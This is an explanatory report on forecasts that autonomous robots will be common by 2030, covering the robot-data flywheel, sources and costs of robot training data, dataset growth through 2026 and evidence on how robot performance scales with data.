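# Autonomous robots at scale by 2030 and the data flywheel: timelines, bottlenecks and the link to AI progress

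## What is being forecast: useful robots, a data flywheel and a robot economy

A general-purpose robot is a machine whose software can take on many physical tasks in places that weren't prepared for it. Factory robots have existed for decades, but most repeat one programmed movement. Developers of newer robots use the methods behind chatbots, training one large neural network on many examples of tasks done well. The internet has few such examples for robots, so developers hope that robots will eventually generate their own. A robot at work records what it senses and does, the recordings improve its software, and better software lets companies deploy more robots. The industry calls this loop a data flywheel. Forecasts that useful robots will be common by about 2030 rely on it, as do forecasts that the robots' data or labour will speed up AI as a whole.

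In September 2025, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robot-software company Physical Intelligence, accepted five years as a median estimate for when a robot would run a household by itself, which gives 2030. He meant a robot that takes one standing instruction (dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays) and carries it out for six months or a year. In the podcast interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he first said only "single-digit" years, and Dwarkesh Patel, the host, suggested narrower ranges until they reached five. Levine held the estimate loosely, and it assumed some luck in combining ideas that researchers already have.

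Levine thought the date on which the flywheel starts was more informative. He hoped to have a robot doing work people actually want within one or two years of the interview, so by September 2027 at the latest.

### Three dates

Talk of "when robots arrive" can refer to any of three events, and many years may separate them.

The earliest milestone is the point at which robots do some paid job well enough that the work also yields useful data. Paid work alone does not qualify. In *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview with The Peterman Post, Levine gave the example of a car-factory arm that makes a million welds a month, which would at best provide the data for a robot that welds cars. He also named a milestone that is easy to turn into a test. Developers put a robot into a home or factory that its training did not cover, let it work, and check whether learning from its own experience raises its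 reliability to a practical level or whether it stalls at around 50%. The test also needs a paying customer and a control. Software improves for many reasons over a few months, so developers should compare the new version with a frozen copy of the old one under the same conditions, as *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends.

Whether this date has passed is arguable. In May 2026, Levine told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that his company, Physical Intelligence, had so far run experiments, such as a robot that folds boxes at a chocolate factory across the street and another that makes coffee in the office. By October, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) described other firms running the company's models on their own machines, including a wheel loader on a commercial job in Utah. There is now a paying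 customer, but the company presents these cases as evidence that partners can improve a robot without the company's help, which is a weaker claim than that paid work has improved the general model. In the Peterman Post interview, Levine said flywheels in fairly structured workplaces might start "now or next year", with homes a few years behind.

The next forecast is when robots will work in large numbers. Levine described to Heater a world where a million robots collect experience and the difficulty shifts from getting data to choosing what to throw away. A million is therefore a reasonable threshold, provided it counts only robots that run learned software and do paid work without each needing its own operator. If each robot worked 2,000 hours a year, the fleet would log 2 billion robot-hours annually (a robot-hour is one robot operating for one hour).

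The last date is when robots do a sizeable share of all physical work. Patel argued that a robot able to run a house could also do most blue-collar jobs, so the two should arrive together. Levine did not accept that inference. Patel then compared the revenue of language model companies, perhaps $20–30 billion a year at the time, with $30–40 trillion of knowledge work, a ratio of somewhat under a thousandth. He asked whether robots could reach that fraction of physical work in five years. Levine declined to name a percentage. He expected robots to take on a wider range of work gradually, as coding assistants had, with a person and a robot together doing better than either alone.

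Hours are a cleaner test than revenue for robots, because cheap robots could do a lot of work but bring in little revenue. One percent of physical working hours would be a modest threshold for "sizeable". If 100 million people in physical jobs each work 2,000 hours a year, one percent of their time is 2 billion hours. Supplying that would take the whole million-robot fleet, even if every robot did as much work as a person. Large numbers of robots could therefore be at work in 2030 and still do only a tiny share of the world's physical labour.

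Many published forecasts date a different milestone, the robot "ChatGPT moment". Dong Jing's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* reports that several speakers at a Shanghai forum in July 2026 put it two to five years away. Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot took the phrase to mean a robot that follows open-ended instructions on everyday tasks out of the box, with a basic success rate of 70 to 80%. A robot that fails one task in four still needs somebody nearby, so the milestone could arrive on schedule without settling any of the commercial questions.

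### Which robots count, and how to count them

Most robots now in use are not the kind these forecasts describe. The largest group is fixed industrial robots, with about 5 million in the world's factories according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *New World Robotics Data* (2026). A typical one is bolted to the floor and repeats the same path with great precision. Levine told Patel that car-assembly robots were "just not the right kind to think about", and guessed that fewer than 100,000 arms of the right kind existed in 2025.

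Mobile warehouse robots carry shelves, bins or pallets across a floor. They make up much of transport and logistics, the largest category in the IFR's count of professional service robots. Their skill is navigation, and most of them never grasp anything, so the data they collect is of little use for training robots in manipulation (handling objects), where general-purpose robots are weakest.

Arms that run learned software are closer to what the forecasters mean. They are often mounted in pairs on a table or a wheeled base, and they can be cheap. Physical Intelligence paid about $3,000 per arm in 2025, while the research robot Levine used in 2014 cost $400,000. A camera and a good model can correct the arm's errors as it moves, so the arm can be less precise.

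"Humanoid" describes a robot's body shape, which doesn't show how the robot is controlled. The same humanoid may replay a rehearsed dance, copy a remote operator's motions, or run a learned program, and only the last is relevant to the forecasts. Levine warned the Peterman Post's listeners that a backflip a robot has practised millions of times is easier than a dull chore with an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar room.

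Official statistics do not separate these cases well. The international standard the IFR uses defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes. The definition does not specify where the program comes from, so a welding arm and an arm with learned software can be counted together.

A forecast depends as much on what is measured as on which robots are included. Shipments count the machines that left a factory in a given period, including those sent to research labs, trade shows and data-collection centres. The installed stock counts machines in place, whether busy or idle. Autonomous working hours count the time robots spend doing useful work without a person controlling them. If a manufacturer ships 10,000 robots, half go to laboratories, and the other 5,000 work 20 hours a week with people steering them for 30%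 of that time, the fleet delivers 70,000 autonomous hours a week. That is about 4% of what 10,000 machines could do around the clock, so estimating work from shipments alone could overstate it by a factor of twenty or more.

### How a learned robot program works

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In older systems, engineers wrote it by hand. A learned policy is a neural network, and since 2023 the dominant type has been the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output movements.

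Google's RT-2 was the first model to be called a vision-language-action model. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how it worked. The model received a camera image and a prompt asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction. It produced eight numbers, seven of which set the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received the same prompt with a new image, and this repeated, perhaps dozens of times, until the task was finished. The robot training data consisted of more than 130,000 task recordings, which Google's staff made by steering 13 robots over 17 months. The model could also use what it had learned from internet data. When researchers asked for a Coke can to be taken to Taylor Swift, the robot grasped the can and moved it towards her photograph, although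 she appeared in none of the robot recordings.

Later designs, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, changed the output. As Levine explained to Patel, π0 adds a separate module called an "action expert" to an open model from Google. The action expert produces continuous movements by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a smooth motion. The model takes camera images and an instruction and produces a short burst of movements. For a broad order such as "clean up the kitchen", it can first generate an intermediate step, such as picking up a dish. By Patel's figures, the 2025 version had roughly 2 billion parameters, took about a tenth of a second to respond and had only about one second of past input as context. One model can also control several embodiments, or robot bodies. Levine told Heater that its output was a fixed list of about 38 numbers, enough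 for the most complex robot the company had used, with zeros filling the unused places for simpler ones.

Policies acquire their skill in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded actions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer logs the camera images and the state of the joints. During training, the model predicts the next action from one moment in the log, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the difference between that prediction and what the person did. This procedure doesn't measure whether the task succeeded, such as whether a shirt ended up folded. It also requires a robot and a person for every hour recorded.

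In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts, a person or an automated system marks each as a success or a failure, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Formally, it maximises the expected reward, whereas imitation learning minimises the average gap between the policy's action and the demonstrated one. Reinforcement learning suits a working fleet much better because robots can generate attempts without a demonstrator and can in principle surpass one.

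Reinforcement learning works badly from scratch, though. At Google, Levine helped set up a room of robot arms that did nothing but grasp objects; *Physical AI* puts the total at more than 800,000 attempts on up to 14 robots. The arms learned to pick up almost anything. But in the Peterman interview, published in Chinese in 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), he recalled that this skill was a poor basis for learning harder ones. He now favours building broad prior knowledge first, largely by imitation, and then refining it by reinforcement. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects the same order, with much of the reinforcement done in simulation.

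The refining stage determines whether a robot is worth buying. According to 机器之心, Levine thinks a robot becomes valuable only when it works unattended, and that getting from 95% success to nearly 100% is still an unsolved problem. At 200 repetitions per shift, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time fails ten times a shift on average, so somebody has to stand by. At 99.9% success, it fails about once every five shifts.

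### The loop and the condition for it to sustain itself

The flywheel has four steps:

1. Deploy. Robots do useful work with the current policy.
2. Record. They save what happened, above all the interventions, the moments when a person had to correct, take over from or reset the robot. Routine successes are plentiful, and a sample of them is enough.
3. Train. Developers clean the recordings and use them to produce a candidate policy.
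4. Redeploy. The candidate replaces the old policy only if it does better in trials that the training data never touched.

*Physical AI* writes the loop as equations with much the same parts (collect, curate, train, accept). It warns that if developers keep using the same test to accept candidates, the policy gradually overfits to that test, so they need to refresh the trials now and then. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, stresses that from one round to the next, a more capable policy should take on harder tasks and so gather better data.

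Physical Intelligence's customers already go through a version of this cycle. After training a model on their own demonstrations, they see where it fails on the robot and let those failures guide the next round of recording. One customer, Almond, had a robot deburring parts for its own assembly after four days. But so far this is ordinary product development, in which the developer pays for each round. Levine used "self-sustaining" only for the case where collecting the data is itself valuable work.

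Paid data collection can cost much more than gathering data from robots that earn revenue. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) puts paid collection at roughly $50–$200 an hour. In an invented example, a robot earns $20 an hour and costs $8 to run, and a $30-an-hour supervisor watches five robots. Each robot-hour makes a $6 profit, and the data is free. With only two robots per supervisor, each robot-hour loses $3. That is still much less than paid collection costs, but investors have to cover the loss.

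Even with free data, a flywheel also needs each round to add enough capability to bring in new work worth more than the round cost. If cleaning, training and testing cost $1 million, then at $6 an hour the improvement must bring in about 167,000 extra hours of work, or about 83 more robots each working 2,000 hours a year. Raising a policy's success rate from 80% to 90% may add no robots, because the customer still needs a person standing there, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% may add hundreds.

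Customers and developers also want robots to do different jobs. Buyers prefer repetitive tasks that a robot already does reliably, but Levine told Heater that the model stops learning from some of these tasks after a few hours. It learns most from jobs that the robot does decently but still gets wrong in unforeseen ways. He describes a trade-off between starting early in structured settings, where robots improve slowly, and starting later in homes, where they learn more per hour but must be safer and more skilled. The early route could well produce a good box-folding business without producing a data flywheel.

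Patel also questioned why robots would create a data flywheel when millions of people already used language models in 2025 and no obvious flywheel had followed. Levine replied that a slower one did exist, with engineers studying how people used the models and adjusting them. He added that physical mistakes are easier to learn from, because a badly folded shirt is easy to see and the robot can try again, whereas someone who receives a wrong answer may never notice. This is plausible for shirts but less so for a slightly loose screw. Evidence could settle the question, but *Physical AI* points out that few studies relate a robot's capability to the total amount of real interaction behind it, including human effort.

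### Two links to AI in general

Robots might affect the wider pace of AI through data or labour. On the data side, Levine hopes that a model that has learned to act in the physical world will also reason better about other things. If the knowledge transfers at all, this effect could begin once a varied fleet is recording useful experience, around the second date or even before it, without robots in every workplace.

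The labour link concerns construction. Patel cited projections of 100 to 300 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030, which even at the lower end would mean trillions of dollars of new building a year, and asked whether there would be enough people to lay the solar panels and assemble the data centres. Levine answered that robots could help "in principle, quite a lot", and that they need not look like people. This link requires robots that do a noticeable share of the physical work on building sites and in factories, which means reaching the third date at least in those trades. The quality of the recordings hardly matters for this link.

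## Where robot training data comes from and how much each source can supply

Developers of language models started with text that people had already written. Potter cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, accessible text and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock. Somebody has to produce most robot data from scratch, and the most useful hours are also the most expensive because recording them requires the robot itself. Cheaper recordings lack data on the robot's joints, its commands or the forces at its fingertips.

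### Recordings made by people

Teleoperation gives the fullest record, including the robot's own commands and movements. But the operator often feels nothing through the controls, which according to Potter makes the recordings weak on dexterous work, and only a fraction of them are useful for training. Cheaper hardware has not solved the problem of scale. *Physical AI* prices a complete two-armed system at about $20,000, or $10 an hour over 2,000 hours of use, but the operator's wages are extra, and somebody must put the objects back after each attempt. For the research dataset DROID (2024), 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect 350 hours. Given that pace, figures of $50 to $200 an hour for paid collection are plausible.

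Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. The best-known design, UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface), puts robot-style fingers on a handle with a camera at the wrist and costs a few hundred dollars. Software reconstructs the gripper's path, and a policy can reuse the movements because the fingers match the robot's. *Physical AI* reports that three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places in 12 person-hours. Because the recordings don't involve a robot arm, developers must check afterwards that the robot can reach wherever the person's hand went. The recordings also lack force data unless the gripper has touch sensors.

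Wearable exoskeletons record more of the arm's movement. AirExo-2, which has the same joints as its target robot, costs about $600 for two arms. Its users finished a test task in 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 17.3 seconds by teleoperation. But somebody has to wear it, and it suits robots with that particular arm.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report from the Chinese phone maker's robotics group, shows how far developers have moved towards collecting data with handheld grippers. Xiaomi pretrained its model on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from UMI grippers and had about 7,200 hours from its own robots. The report describes teleoperation as slow, costly and repetitive, because it tends to cover a narrow range of tasks and rooms.

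Egocentric recording needs only a camera on the head, and people can do it during their normal work. It produces video, sometimes with measured head and hand positions, but no robot commands or joint readings. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) therefore estimated 21 points on each hand from the video and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The estimates were noisy, and the model received a placeholder in place of the robot's own joint positions. To link this data to a real robot, the researchers added about 50 hours of human recordings made with the robot's camera set-up and 4 hours of teleoperation.

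Workers who record training data earn little for it. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese garment factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour (about $1.40) to wear a camera. Mifeng, a data company that the robot maker AgiBot incubated, offers a base rate of 20 yuan per usable hour, or up to 45 with daily bonuses, but equipment rental costs 19 to 39 yuan a day. Recordings made without a robot sell for 100 to 300 yuan an hour.

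Preparing the footage can cost far more than shooting it. An unnamed industry expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* put capture at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700 yuan. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the sale prices unless the expert meant custom orders with detailed labels. Automation should lower the preparation cost. Xiaomi's software labelled its whole 100,000-hour collection in roughly two weeks.

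Hardly any of the cheap recordings include force or touch. A hand holding a paper cup looks much the same on video whether it grips loosely or is about to crush the cup. Extra sensors fill only part of the gap. A force sensor at the wrist measures the total load but not how it spreads across the fingertips. Some touch sensors film a soft pad from the inside, typically at 60 images a second, which is too slow to catch some brief slips and knocks.

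### Internet video and simulation

Online video is by far the largest record of human work. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the parcel-robot company Ambi Robotics, estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg doubts that robots can learn much from it, because extracting exact finger movements from two-dimensional video is an unsolved problem and he did not expect a solution soon. Developers are trying to use video anyway. Runway's *Praxis-1*, for example, adapts a model pretrained on video to control real robots.

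Levine sees a different difficulty, which is that a model learning to predict video can spend its effort on clouds, traffic or passers-by, whereas people who write text have already picked out what matters to people. He told Patel that someone who watched assorted sports for a year, and only then learned that they had to play tennis, would be poorly prepared. Someone who knew in advance would watch differently. If robots work the same way, a modest amount of experience in controlling a body could make the existing video much more useful, and the number of hours of robot data would understate the data's value.

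Simulation, by contrast, supplies exact commands, exact positions and easy resets, but a program calculates what happens when the robot touches something. *Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA generated 780,000 simulated recordings for GR00T N1 in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Another system, MimicGen, turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000. It cuts each demonstration into pieces, shifts the pieces to fit new object positions, joins them up and keeps only the versions that succeed in the simulator. This produces more examples of the strategies people demonstrated, but no new strategies.

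Simulated data works best when success depends on shape and position. Researchers pretrained a copy of Physical Intelligence's π0 only on 630,000 simulated recordings. It matched the official version, which the company had pretrained largely on data from real robots. On four tasks where the simulation closely resembled the real set-up, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples worked as well as 200 real ones.

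Contact is harder to simulate. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, keeps its calculations manageable by letting solid objects sink into each other very slightly. This is harmless in many tasks, but in a tight assembly a simulated part can slide into place where a real one would jam. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by learning to exploit such errors. In a study of robots pushing objects across a table, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the real data grew as well.

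A learned world model replaces the hand-written physics with a neural network that predicts what will happen next, usually as video. DreamGen tuned a video model to a humanoid robot, generated videos of the robot doing new tasks, and used a second network to infer the robot's movements from them. The humanoid learned 22 new behaviours, although its real demonstrations covered only one pick-and-place task in one setting.

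World models trained on demonstrations tend to predict that whatever the robot tries will work, because demonstrations rarely include failures. In *WoW*, Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on 2 million recordings from real robots. They still found "physical hallucinations" and added a second model to criticise and correct its output. Synthetic data greatly extends real robot data, but somebody still has to collect the real data, preferably including failed attempts.

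### Robots at work

A working robot records its commands, their real-world effects and its mistakes, all on the body that the policy will control. The supply of this data depends on how many robots are good enough to deploy and on whether anyone saves what they record. Goldberg notes that industry saves little of the data from its thousands of robots, partly because most of them repeat one task.

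One study in *Physical AI* found that when robots practised by themselves in a laboratory, resetting objects, detecting success and keeping conditions stable still took a lot of effort. In some tasks, a few human demonstrations helped more than many extra autonomous attempts. Robots doing paid work avoid part of this effort, since the next parcel arrives whether or not the last one was handled successfully. Ambi's sorting machines gathered about 190,000 hours (22 years) of data in four years, nearly all of it from handling parcels.

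### From 2,000 hours to a million

Robots recorded the main training collections of 2023 and 2024. The largest, Open X-Embodiment, pooled data from 34 laboratories, and OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) estimates that it contains about 2,000 hours. In November 2025, the robot-software company Generalist announced a collection more than a hundred times as long. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company was adding over 10,000 hours a week, and the total Generalist gave five months later is consistent with that rate.

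Others have since matched or passed it. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (凤凰网, 2026), a reprint of 易's article, gives Mifeng's total. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes NVIDIA's collection, a tenth of which the company has published. *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026) covers an open release of similar size by the data company Lightwheel.

| Date | Collection | Size | Recorded by | Source |
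|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | BridgeData V2 | 60,096 recordings | Low-cost robot arms | *Physical AI* |
| 2024 | DROID | 350 hours | Teleoperated arms | *Physical AI* |
| 2024 | Open X-Embodiment | About 2,000 hours | 22 kinds of robot | OpenDriveLab |
| March 2025 | AgiBot World | Over 1 million recordings | 100 robots of one model | OpenDriveLab |
| November 2025 | Generalist | 270,000 hours | People with wearable devices | Generalist |
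| February 2026 | EgoScale | 20,854 hours | People with cameras | Zheng and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Generalist | Over 500,000 hours | People with wearable devices | Generalist |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 100,000 hours | People with handheld grippers | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
| August 2026 | Mifeng | Over 1 million hours | Mainly people with robot-free devices | 凤凰网 |
| September 2026 | Lightwheel | 100,000 hours | People with cameras | Paxton |
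| November 2026 | NVIDIA | 1 million hours | People with cameras and hand tracking | O’Shei |

Companies count hours differently, and an hour of raw video is less useful than an hour that has passed quality checks. A further tenfold rise still looks feasible. Mifeng had built 20,000 recording devices by August. If each recorded two usable hours a day, together they would add another million hours in 25 days. The retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each.

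Demand is also growing. 조 (2026) reports in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* that one American robot-data company is asking Twelve Labs, a video-analysis firm, to process at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. Maxinsights, which pays people to film their housework, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million to $250 million within a year, according to 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*.

China also has dedicated centres where rows of operators steer robots through set tasks. Robot makers told Yicai Global (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, September 2026) that the quality of bought data varies and that such centres lack the complexity of real workplaces. Collection is now spreading into homes. Gasgoo's *China Mobile also turns its attention to embodied data collection* (2026) describes a planned national network that would draw on the phone company's hundreds of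 thousands of shops, with a first base in Chenzhou, Hunan.

Data from actual robots has grown much more slowly. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) put the world's stock of usable, high-quality data at only a few hundred thousand hours in June.

### The "100,000-year data gap"

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and in August 2025 the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year's worth. At the current rate, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to get a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset. He proposed combining learned models with conventional engineering so that robots can start paid work sooner and collect the data there. This is an argument for the data flywheel,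 and Goldberg co-founded a company that runs one.

The conversion from text to years is sound. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, or 175 million a year. Over 100,000 years that is 17.5 trillion tokens, in line with the "tens of trillions" that Potter gives for today's biggest models. But the number of years depends heavily on which model is the target. GPT-3, which was already good enough for some paid copywriting, learned from about 300 billion tokens. Reading that many at the same speed would take 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, which is not far above what JD.com alone plans to collect.

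The assumption of a constant rate has proved the least accurate. A million hours is 114 years, and the Twelve Labs order is for 7.3 million hours a year, or more than 800 years of video. The full 100,000 years would be 876 million hours. At 100 yuan an hour, filming that much would cost about $12.5 billion before processing, which big technology companies could raise.

Goldberg could fairly answer that these recordings show people and lack the motor commands his definition requires. Counting only data from real robots, even 300,000 hours is 34 years. How far the gap has closed therefore depends on how many hours of human recordings it takes to replace one hour of robot data, which varies with the task and with how closely the robot's hand resembles a human one.

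Levine objected to comparing datasets by time or raw volume because successive moments of robot data are highly correlated. A camera taking 30 images a second records 1,800 in a minute, most of them nearly identical, while a page of text keeps adding new information. This correlation alone would make the gap wider than Goldberg's figure. But Levine thought it fairer to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on images and text together. By his company's last count before September 2025, that gap was between 10- and 100-fold.

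He also said that nobody knows how much data robots need. He thought it reasonable to guess that they need as much experience as language models do, but more useful to ask how much they need before the flywheel can start. That could be far less, especially since most robot models start from a vision-language model and can already recognize a cup. Goldberg's figure is a poor forecast, but it still shows how little of the data comes from robots themselves.

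### What 86 robots could record

A robot that runs 16 hours a day logs 5,840 hours a year. If only hours mattered, about 86 such robots could match Generalist's half a million hours within a year, and about 150,000 could match Goldberg's 100,000 years in the same period.

Suppose the 86 robots all fold the same cardboard box, one every 30 seconds. After a year they will have recorded about 60 million folds, and each robot will have spent 5,840 hours at one bench. The EgoScale recordings total 20,854 hours across 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks, or roughly two hours per scene. In language modelling, returns fall quickly once a model has seen the same text more than about four times, and *Physical AI* argues that much robot data behaves like repeated data. Extra hours can therefore add very little. OpenDriveLab found that pretraining on 236 hours of AgiBot's recordings gave better results than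 pretraining on the 2,000 hours of Open X-Embodiment.

The kind of job matters more than the size of the fleet. If the same 86 robots each cleaned a different home every day, they would clean about 31,000 homes in a year without working more hours.

### What deployment adds

People without robots now record the largest pretraining sets, so a latecomer can pay people to wear cameras instead of building a fleet first. This weakens one common argument for the flywheel, that the first company with a big fleet would have a data lead others could hardly buy. Generalist pretrained without robot data, then used about one hour of it for each task it reported. Recording people also helps the case for autonomous robots at scale by 2030, because broad training data can grow before robots are good enough to sell.

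Human recordings cannot show what happens after a robot makes its own mistake. Suppose a policy goes wrong with probability ε at each of T steps. If its training never covered the situation that follows, it may keep failing until the task ends. An error at step *t* then spoils the remaining T − *t* steps, so the expected loss over the whole task is about εT²/2 steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is five bad steps per attempt. If the policy has learned to recover within three steps, the loss falls to about 3εT, or 0.3 steps. *Physical AI* gives formal versions of both results, and the second requires training data that includes the situations the policy's own actions lead to. People wearing cameras cannot record those situations in advance because they depend on the policy.

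Deployment is therefore more useful for collecting rare failures than for supplying data in bulk, and fleet size does matter for collecting them. As a policy improves, its failures become rarer and so harder to study. If the box-folding policy fails once in a thousand attempts, one robot running 16 hours a day produces about 700 failures a year, while the 86 robots produce about 60,000.

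## How much better robots get with more data

The largest robot training datasets are now hundreds of times the size of those in 2024. To estimate how much robots improve with more data, researchers train the same model on datasets of increasing size and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results.

Most robot scaling laws measure prediction, not finished work. The usual measure is the validation error, the average gap between predicted and recorded movements in recordings held back from training. For its GEN-0 model, Generalist fitted this formula:

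L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the pretrained model's validation error on a particular job after some further training for that job. D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the pretraining dataset. D_c is a fitted constant, the dataset size at which L would equal 1. The exponent α sets how fast L falls as D grows.

Generalist gives no value for α, so the values here are assumptions. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the error by 21%, because 10^−0.1 is about 0.79. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. If α is 0.2, halving it takes only 32 times as much. A small difference in α can therefore move a forecast by years.

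Two people fold the same shirt differently, so no model can predict every movement, and some error would remain even with unlimited data. The formula omits this and lets the error shrink towards zero. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot maker Astribot, adds a constant for the remaining error. If that made up half of today's total, ten times as much data at α = 0.1 would cut the total by 10% instead of 21%.

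*EgoScale* fitted a different curve, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), to models pretrained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. Each tenfold increase in video lowers the error, L, by about 0.007. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.9983), and *IronMind* (2026) found the same shape between 250 and 10,000 hours. *EgoScale* defines D in hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at roughly 3 million hours, which is impossible for a real error, so the curve has to flatten before that. The largest collections already hold a million hours. *EgoScale* does not extrapolate beyond the range it measured.

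### Predicting a movement and finishing a task

A lower validation error doesn't guarantee a more useful robot. The error is an average that weights every moment equally, but a one-centimetre error that hardly matters while the arm crosses the table can ruin the job when the arm is inserting a plug. A robot's mistakes also lead it into situations that aren't in the recordings.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested this question on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their errors on 25 others, and ran 930 attempts on the robot. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did.

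Across different kinds of policy, those with lower validation error succeeded less often. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never moved. Validation could not detect this failure because the person in the recordings always moved. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of the training recordings, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, with no matching improvement in validation error.

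Part of the reversal comes from scoring the policies over different lengths of predicted movement. In attempts where the arm did start, one policy's error predicted success well (a rank correlation of −0.81). Results from one task on one arm can't refute those from much larger datasets, but they are a good reason to check any error curve with robot trials.

### What real robots gained

Several groups have run such trials at more than one dataset size. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues trained LingBot-VLA on teleoperated recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), AgiBot's research team tested its model on 100 short tasks without training it for any of them individually. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues added human video to a fixed collection of robot data.

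| Study | Pretraining data compared | Test on real robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (GEN-0) | Subsets of 270,000 hours | Several jobs, after 5.6 hours of task data | Success rose with more pretraining |
| Zheng and colleagues (EgoScale) | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Five dexterous tasks, after 20 or 100 demonstrations each | Completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Wu and colleagues (LingBot-VLA) | 3,000 to 20,000 robot hours | 25 tasks on three robots | Success rose throughout |
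| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | None to 20,000 hours from handheld grippers | Four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms | Success rose from 26% to 75% |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours, mostly from robots | 100 tasks in unfamiliar scenes | Success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | 14,600 robot hours, with and without 45,900 human hours | 20 tasks, no further training | Success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% |

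All six found that more data helped, and none of those that tried several dataset sizes found a point where it stopped helping. Ma and colleagues also cite Dyna-2, a model whose developers extended pretraining on human video to a million hours and still reported gains. But the studies define success differently and differ in what else changed along with the data.

Generalist pretrained models on different subsets of its collection, then trained each on 16 sets of tasks at once, from building with Lego to packing fast food. Prediction error fell on all 16 with more pretraining data. Evaluators also compared the robots without knowing which model was running. Different people had recorded the pretraining data and the task data in different places, so the models could not simply have memorised the test. Robots reached 99% success on some tasks, but only with the full pretraining collection and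 more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist also found that its 1-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from new data early, while those with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. A developer who tested only a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that more data would no longer improve robots.

Xiaomi tested data scaling on only about 20,000 of the more than 100,000 hours mentioned in its paper's title, because of computing costs, so the test doesn't show what the other 80,000 hours contributed. Xiaomi pretrained its 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the smaller set, then gave each version the same training on robot data. The first eighth, about 2,500 hours, raised the success rate from 26% to 53%. The last doubling added 6 percentage points.

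EgoScale's score of 0.71 includes partial credit, so it is not a 71% success rate. A robot that separates one card from a deck but never puts it in the holder gets half credit.

LingBot-VLA improved with more data but still failed most of the time. After pretraining on 20,000 hours of data and training on 130 demonstrations for each task, it succeeded in about 17% of attempts on a benchmark of 100 tasks. That beat the 13% achieved by Physical Intelligence's π0.5 but is still too low for a commercial product.

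*GE-Act 2.0* has the widest set of tasks, with 10 attempts at each task per robot and dataset size. It didn't hold computing power constant, so models with more data could also train for longer. All the models, including the "300-hour" one, started from components pretrained on more than 30,000 hours. The gain from 17.1% to 44.1% is therefore what a developer might get in practice from a bigger final training stage, not the effect of data alone.

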